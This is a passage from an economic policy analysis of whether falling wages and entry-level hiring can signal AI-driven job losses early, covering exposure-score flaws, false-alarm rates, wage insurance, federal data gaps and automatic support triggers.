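| 4 | Posted wages | Months, if employers can lower their offers | Days | High | Pay disclosure laws, changes in the jobs advertised |
| 5 | Freelance rates | Probably the longest of any pay measure | No regular public series | Very high | Newcomers to a platform, the mix of projects |
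| 6 | Pay of stayers | Short, because most raises come once a year | Weeks in private payroll data | Low | Inflation, growing experience |
| 7 | Average occupational pay | None, and it can rise while jobs disappear | About a year | Low | Which workers leave |
| 8 | Labor share | None | One to two months, then revisions | High compared with any effect of AI so far | Imports, profits, a shift of sales between firms |

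Entry-level hiring ranks first because it has moved more than most pay measures and the public can follow it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a Canaries Dashboard, which the lab updates monthly from the ADP payroll records of 25,000 firms. Anyone can use it to check whether the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations is still growing.

These missing hires are already job losses, and they are an early warning only if older workers lose jobs later. The Stanford lab sees faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34, but total employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing. The signal has also become less certain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method.

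Job-to-job moves rank above starting pay because they mostly fell earlier than starting pay did in the data of Azar and colleagues. Starting pay data also have many gaps. Only about 14% of the study's observations come from combinations of firm, occupation and city that filled a position every year. The other combinations have no starting pay for some years, and these gaps will be most common where hiring has stopped, which is where a forecaster most needs the figure.

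Freelance rates might move first, but nobody regularly publishes prices for a standard piece of work. Average pay is among the weakest early indicators because it can rise faster where job growth is slower. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares US office occupations by how much of their work consists of carrying out tasks rather than evaluating the results. From 2019 to 2025, employment grew more slowly in the occupations with more execution, but average pay grew faster. The regression implies about 11% more pay growth in an occupation made up entirely of execution than in one with none. Average pay may have grown faster because lower-paid workers left first or because the remaining work became more skilled.

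Other public trackers add less. The Stanford lab also follows 12 economy-wide signs that AI is transforming growth, and in May 2026 it found no evidence in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. It rates the capital share, the part of income that does not go to workers, as strong evidence because it keeps rising, but it was rising long before ChatGPT. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) covers pay, headcount and employer demand, but Revelio also supplied the data for Azar and colleagues, so its tracker could not independently confirm their findings.

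### From what AI can do to what people earn

Before AI lowers pay in an occupation, a model must be able to do some of the work, employers must adopt it, and they must use it to replace labor rather than to help people do more. The resulting drop in demand for labor must then reduce pay and not only headcount.

Suppose AI could do half of bookkeepers' tasks, firms that employ 40% of bookkeepers have adopted it, and those firms use it for 30% of the tasks it could do. AI has then taken over 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, of the occupation's work. A better model that could do 60% of the tasks would raise this share to 7.2%, but spreading adoption to firms with 80% of bookkeepers would double it to 12%. If demand for bookkeepers falls by 6% and the elasticity of labor demand is 0.5, pay falls by 6% when the elasticity of labor supply is 0.5 and by 2.4% when it is 2.

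An exposure score estimates only the first of these numbers. Adoption can change much faster, and its official measure is crude. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of firms were using AI in any capacity. The survey records whether firms use AI, but not how much or for what.

### What exposure scores miss

The economist Levanon found no sign that white-collar occupations with higher exposure scores were losing more jobs, as they should be if the scores measured the risk of replacement. Levanon used official job counts for 29 groups of occupations in 2023–2025 and adjusted for growth in the industries that employ them. Employment growth had a correlation of +0.05 with the Eloundou ratings and +0.28 with an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. On the older index, the more exposed groups grew slightly faster, although with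 only 29 groups that could be chance.

Both scores rate much professional work as highly as clerical work, but clerical occupations shrank by 4.8% a year relative to their industries, while engineers, lawyers and many managers gained jobs. Employment of customer service representatives grew 3.2% a year in 2015–2019, then shrank 4.2% a year. Levanon's explanation is that a job is vulnerable when employers can write its output down as a procedure and check the result. A records clerk has little left to do once software does the procedural tasks, while a manager still has to persuade people and answer for decisions.

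Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar split by age. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, and experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge from practice. However, Levanon's explanation came after the results, and Levanon accepts that office hiring slowed generally in the same years. The Eloundou ratings also separate the young workers who lost jobs from those who did not, but they work poorly as a forecast for everyone in an occupation.

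*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) tested a newer score on 296 occupation-region pairs and found a rank correlation of −0.04 with employment change between May 2023 and May 2024. The test was unlikely to detect a relationship, because the official estimates for those two dates share four of their six survey panels.

Scores built from observed use seem like the obvious remedy, but they depend on who the AI company's customers are. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% of its enterprise traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut express the problem roughly as

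measured exposure = true exposure × (share of the platform's conversations / share of all jobs) + error

Computer workers' ratio in the consumer product is about 9, so they would score about nine times as high as an occupation with a ratio of 1 even if both had the same true exposure.

To test how much the source of the conversations matters, researchers rebuilt Anthropic's observed-exposure score ten times, changing only that source. Each time, they ran the same regression on 13.1 million census survey responses from 2015 to 2024. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. A one standard deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with Claude's earliest consumer data and 0.22 with the latest. Enterprise data gave the opposite sign from consumer data in every release that had both.

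They then reweighted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of jobs. The employment effect shrank by 42% with Microsoft Copilot's data and by 93% with Claude's, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero. This matters for the Apollo study, which uses Anthropic's score. The correction adjusts only for which occupations use the platform, not for which of their tasks people use it for.

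A usage score can also miss replacement. If a firm dismisses its copywriters and generates product descriptions automatically, the copywriters' conversations disappear from the logs, and the occupation may look less exposed. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are a better measure of how AI helps the people who still use it than of replacement across the whole workforce.

Usage data are still the only large source that separates handing whole tasks to a model from working alongside it. Only the first kind of use was associated with fewer young workers. The most useful measure would combine a capability rating, a representative survey of who uses AI, and the share of use that replaces work. Yin and Ogut recommend keeping those parts separate, which would also let forecasters see which one changed before pay did.

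### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a forecaster watches 200 exposed occupations, and 15% of them, or 30, will lose jobs within three years. Falling starting pay flags 60% of those 30, which is 18 occupations. It also flags 20% of the other 170, which is 34. Of the 52 flagged occupations, only 18 will lose jobs, or 35%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

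where *b* is the share of occupations that will lose jobs, *h* is the share of those that the signal catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it flags by mistake.

The signal is still informative, since a flag raises an occupation's risk of job losses from 15% to 35% and the absence of one lowers it to 8%. These figures depend heavily on *b*, the share of exposed occupations that will lose jobs, which nobody knows. If *b* is 5%, 14% of flags are correct, and if it is 30%, 56% are.

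Now add a second signal of the same quality, such as job-to-job moves:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Job losers flagged, of 30 | Others flagged, of 170 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay signal alone | 18 | 34 | 35% |
| Both signals, with unrelated errors | 11 | 7 | 61% |
| Both signals, with partly shared errors | 14 | 17 | 45% |
| Either signal, with unrelated errors | 25 | 61 | 29% |

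Requiring both signals makes alarms more reliable but misses more of the occupations that lose jobs. Reliability improves more when the two signals are wrong about different occupations. In the third row, the second signal also flags half of the occupations that the first flagged wrongly. This overlap is realistic for pay and job moves, since a rise in interest rates can weaken both. It would be better to combine starting pay with a measure of how far employers have adopted AI to replace work, because interest rates affect that measure less directly.

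Some missed alarms would remain whatever the second signal, because workers may demand an obsolescence rent and pay may rise before the jobs go.

The acceptable error rate depends on the policy an alarm triggers. If 35% of alarms are right, a program for flagged occupations breaks even only if its benefits are about 2.9 times its cost in the occupations that do lose jobs. If 61% are right, the multiple falls to about 1.6. Sending advisers to talk to employers could easily meet the higher threshold, but paying for two years of retraining might not meet even the lower one.

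### The test nobody seems to have run

All these hit rates are invented. Measuring them would require a regression across occupations such as

employment growth over the next two years = *a* + *β* × pay growth last year + *c* × employment growth last year + error

If *β* is positive, occupations where pay slipped later lost more jobs. The term with *c* matters because shrinking occupations tend to keep shrinking, and without it pay could look predictive just because it fell along with employment. A forecaster should then check the equation on later years that were not used to estimate it. Occupations that take years of training should be tested separately, since an obsolescence rent would make *β* negative there and could cancel a positive *β* elsewhere.

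No published study appears to have run this test on AI-exposed occupations. The nearest work compares changes in pay and employment over the same period. The Economic Policy Institute's *Correlations between occupational employment changes, occupational wage changes* shows that in the US between 1979 and 2007, changes in an occupation's pay explained only about 1% of the variation in changes in its share of employment (a correlation of about 0.1).

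The example uses a generous assumption about how well wages predict job losses. It implies a correlation of about 0.55 between pay growth and later employment growth, if both follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.1 and the same number of alarms, only 18% of flagged occupations would lose jobs, barely more than the 15% expected from choosing occupations at random.

Better measures of pay may give better forecasts. Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2024), in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality*, find that people entering or leaving an occupation earn less than those who stay, so growth pulls average pay down and shrinkage pushes it up. Correcting for this reveals a positive relationship between pay growth and employment growth that raw averages hide. Graetz and Yakymovych (2026), in *Understanding occupational wage growth*, also find a positive relationship in Sweden from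 1996 to 2013, using the premium an occupation pays after accounting for its workers. They infer that changes in demand were the main cause. Neither result shows that pay moved before employment, but both suggest that the test should follow individual workers instead of occupational averages.

Levanon expects employment of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to decline within two to three years, though all three occupations were still growing or roughly flat in the latest figures. If researchers record starting pay in these occupations now, they can later check whether employment declined and, if so, whether pay fell first.

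### Programs that wait for a layoff

US unemployment insurance covers people who lose a job involuntarily. A bookkeeper on $60,000 whose pay is 5% lower for ten years than it would otherwise have been loses $30,000 and cannot claim benefits. A colleague on the same salary who is out of work for six months, collects benefits worth half of that salary, and then finds a job at the same pay loses $15,000.

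Unemployment benefits also miss people whom firms never hire. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that independent contractors and job seekers without recent employment often do not qualify. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims have not risen in line with unemployment in 2026. The law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs applies only to larger employers, and it does not cover firms that shrink by not replacing workers who leave.

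Several AI policy proposals still use job loss as the trigger for action. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with measures that get stronger as unemployment rises, starting at about 5% and reaching recession-level support at about 10%. Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay erodes and asks governments to watch wages and the labor share too, but the framework ties its measures to unemployment.

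That trigger would respond late to AI. The eleven occupations that Apollo calls highly exposed employ 5.8 million people, out of a labor force of about 170 million. If all of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise from 5% to about 8.4%, still short of the second tier.

### Wage insurance

When people lose a job and take a new one at lower pay, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct program for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. People aged 50 or older could skip the program's compulsory training and receive up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $22 an hour to $18 could get $2 an hour, or about $8,000 over two years of full-time work.

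*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms in Census Bureau records and used the age limit for wage insurance as a natural experiment. People who lose a job just before and just after turning 50 differ little, except that only the older group can get wage insurance.

Turning 50 also makes it easier to get disability insurance, which draws some people out of work and would hide part of the benefit. To correct for this, Hyman and colleagues measured the jump at age 50 among workers whose trade assistance applications the government had denied, and subtracted it.

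Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers just under the age limit. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The first spell without a job was about three months shorter, and there was no sign that people settled for worse jobs. Hyman and colleagues estimate that lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue more than covered the cost.

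Other evidence for wage insurance is weaker. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, used Virginia records and found that wage insurance and the program's training may have had similar long-run effects. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap between old and new wages to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had modest effects. A German program paid 50% of the gap and then 30%, but few people used it, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. The US result may also not hold for a national program, since people who return to work faster may take jobs that others would have filled.

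With AI, the bigger problem is that wage insurance starts only after a job loss. If AI lowers pay before the layoff, the insurance also pays less afterward. Suppose a bookkeeper would have earned $30 an hour, but weak raises held pay at $27, and after a layoff the best offer is $21. Insurance that covers half the gap would pay $3 an hour based on the $27 wage, but $4.50 based on the $30 wage. Using the worker's best inflation-adjusted pay from the previous few years as the baseline would recover part of the difference.

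Extending wage insurance to people who keep their jobs would compensate them for pay cuts, but employers could exploit it. If the government covered half of any cut, a firm could lower pay by $4 an hour and its workers would lose only $2, so fewer of them would leave. Age limits create another gap. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance for people over a certain age, but the clearest losses so far are among workers under 26. Wage insurance also wouldn't help graduates who never got a first job in the field, because they have no previous wage to insure.

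### Better data

Federal agencies already collect most of the information that a wage signal would need, but it is spread across sources that researchers cannot easily combine. Beech describes the main ones and their gaps:

| Source | How quickly it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (households) | Monthly, with earnings quarterly | Hard to narrow to one occupation or follow one person for long |
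| Current Employment Statistics (employers) | Monthly | No occupations or worker characteristics |
| Census records linking workers to employers | Quarterly, after 4 to 6 months | No occupations |
| Tax records | One to two years | Slow, though they include independent contractors |
| National Labor Exchange (job ads) | Daily | Online ads only, and pay ranges may differ from actual pay |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Only a yes-or-no question on AI use, without links to workers' pay |

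The most valuable change would be adding occupation and hours to the wage records employers already send to states every quarter. Without hours, $12,000 in a quarter could mean 480 hours at $25 or 400 hours at $30, so researchers can't tell a pay cut from a shorter week. With both additions, they could follow starting pay, the pay of workers who stay in their jobs, job moves and entry-level hiring for most US employees. A growing number of states already collect job titles and hours.

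The Census Bureau could also link its surveys of AI use to its worker records. Chequer and colleagues linked one such survey to tax forms, so this is feasible, but their pay data ended in 2023. Linking the data regularly would show the month or quarter in which employers began using AI, information the best current studies lack.

America's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*. Beech reports that the hub is meant to produce recurring analysis of AI adoption, displacement and wage effects. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require more federal data. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* asks for frequent data on adoption and better tracking of job transitions. Anthropic wants AI companies,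 including itself, to report how customers use their models and how that use affects workers.

### Automatic triggers and the case for waiting

An automatic trigger expands support when a measure crosses a set level, without waiting for Congress. The United States has had one for unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly across states, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Third Way wants support to grow when layoffs spike. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when AI disruption passes defined thresholds.

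Any trigger that requires proof that AI caused the harm will be slow. Economists with payroll records for millions of people cannot yet agree on how much of the gap among young workers comes from AI, so a benefits office has little chance of determining whether AI harmed one accountant. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that OpenAI's support for "industry-specific displacement" would repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

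Brookings makes the general case for patience. Its review finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, partly because measures of AI exposure disagree and other shocks hit the same jobs. Firms have a reason to blame AI for layoffs, since that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. Since ChatGPT's release, the mix of US occupations has changed at about the same pace as it did after the arrival of commercial computers and the internet.

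Acting on a wrong signal also causes harm. In an exercise by Yin and Ogut, a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund allocated by platform usage sent 39% of its money to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking did not identify as exposed. An official warning about an occupation could also discourage students from entering it. Employers might then have to raise pay for the remaining workers, and wages would stop working as a signal just as the government began to rely on them.

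Waiting also has drawbacks. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes from six decades of trade adjustment that help must arrive quickly and match the scale of the disruption. Anthropic proposes opening investment accounts for workers before any disruption is visible, because the accounts take years to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 in five years and $1,630 in ten.

The two positions conflict less if the response starts small. An alarm that is right a third of the time could justify collecting pay data more often in the occupation it flags, or having job centers contact employers there. Retraining money could wait until a second signal appears, and income support could wait until workers actually lose pay or work.

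Wage signals should also carry more weight where workers find it hard to leave, because in theory pay falls first there. Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed US workers have above-average capacity to move to other work. About 6.1 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, and steady employment among them could hide a large loss of pay.

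A trigger for those workers could respond to a sustained fall in starting pay relative to other occupations, whatever the cause. This would avoid arguments over whether AI caused the fall, but it would also pay out after an ordinary slump in one industry, so its cost would depend on how often such slumps happen.
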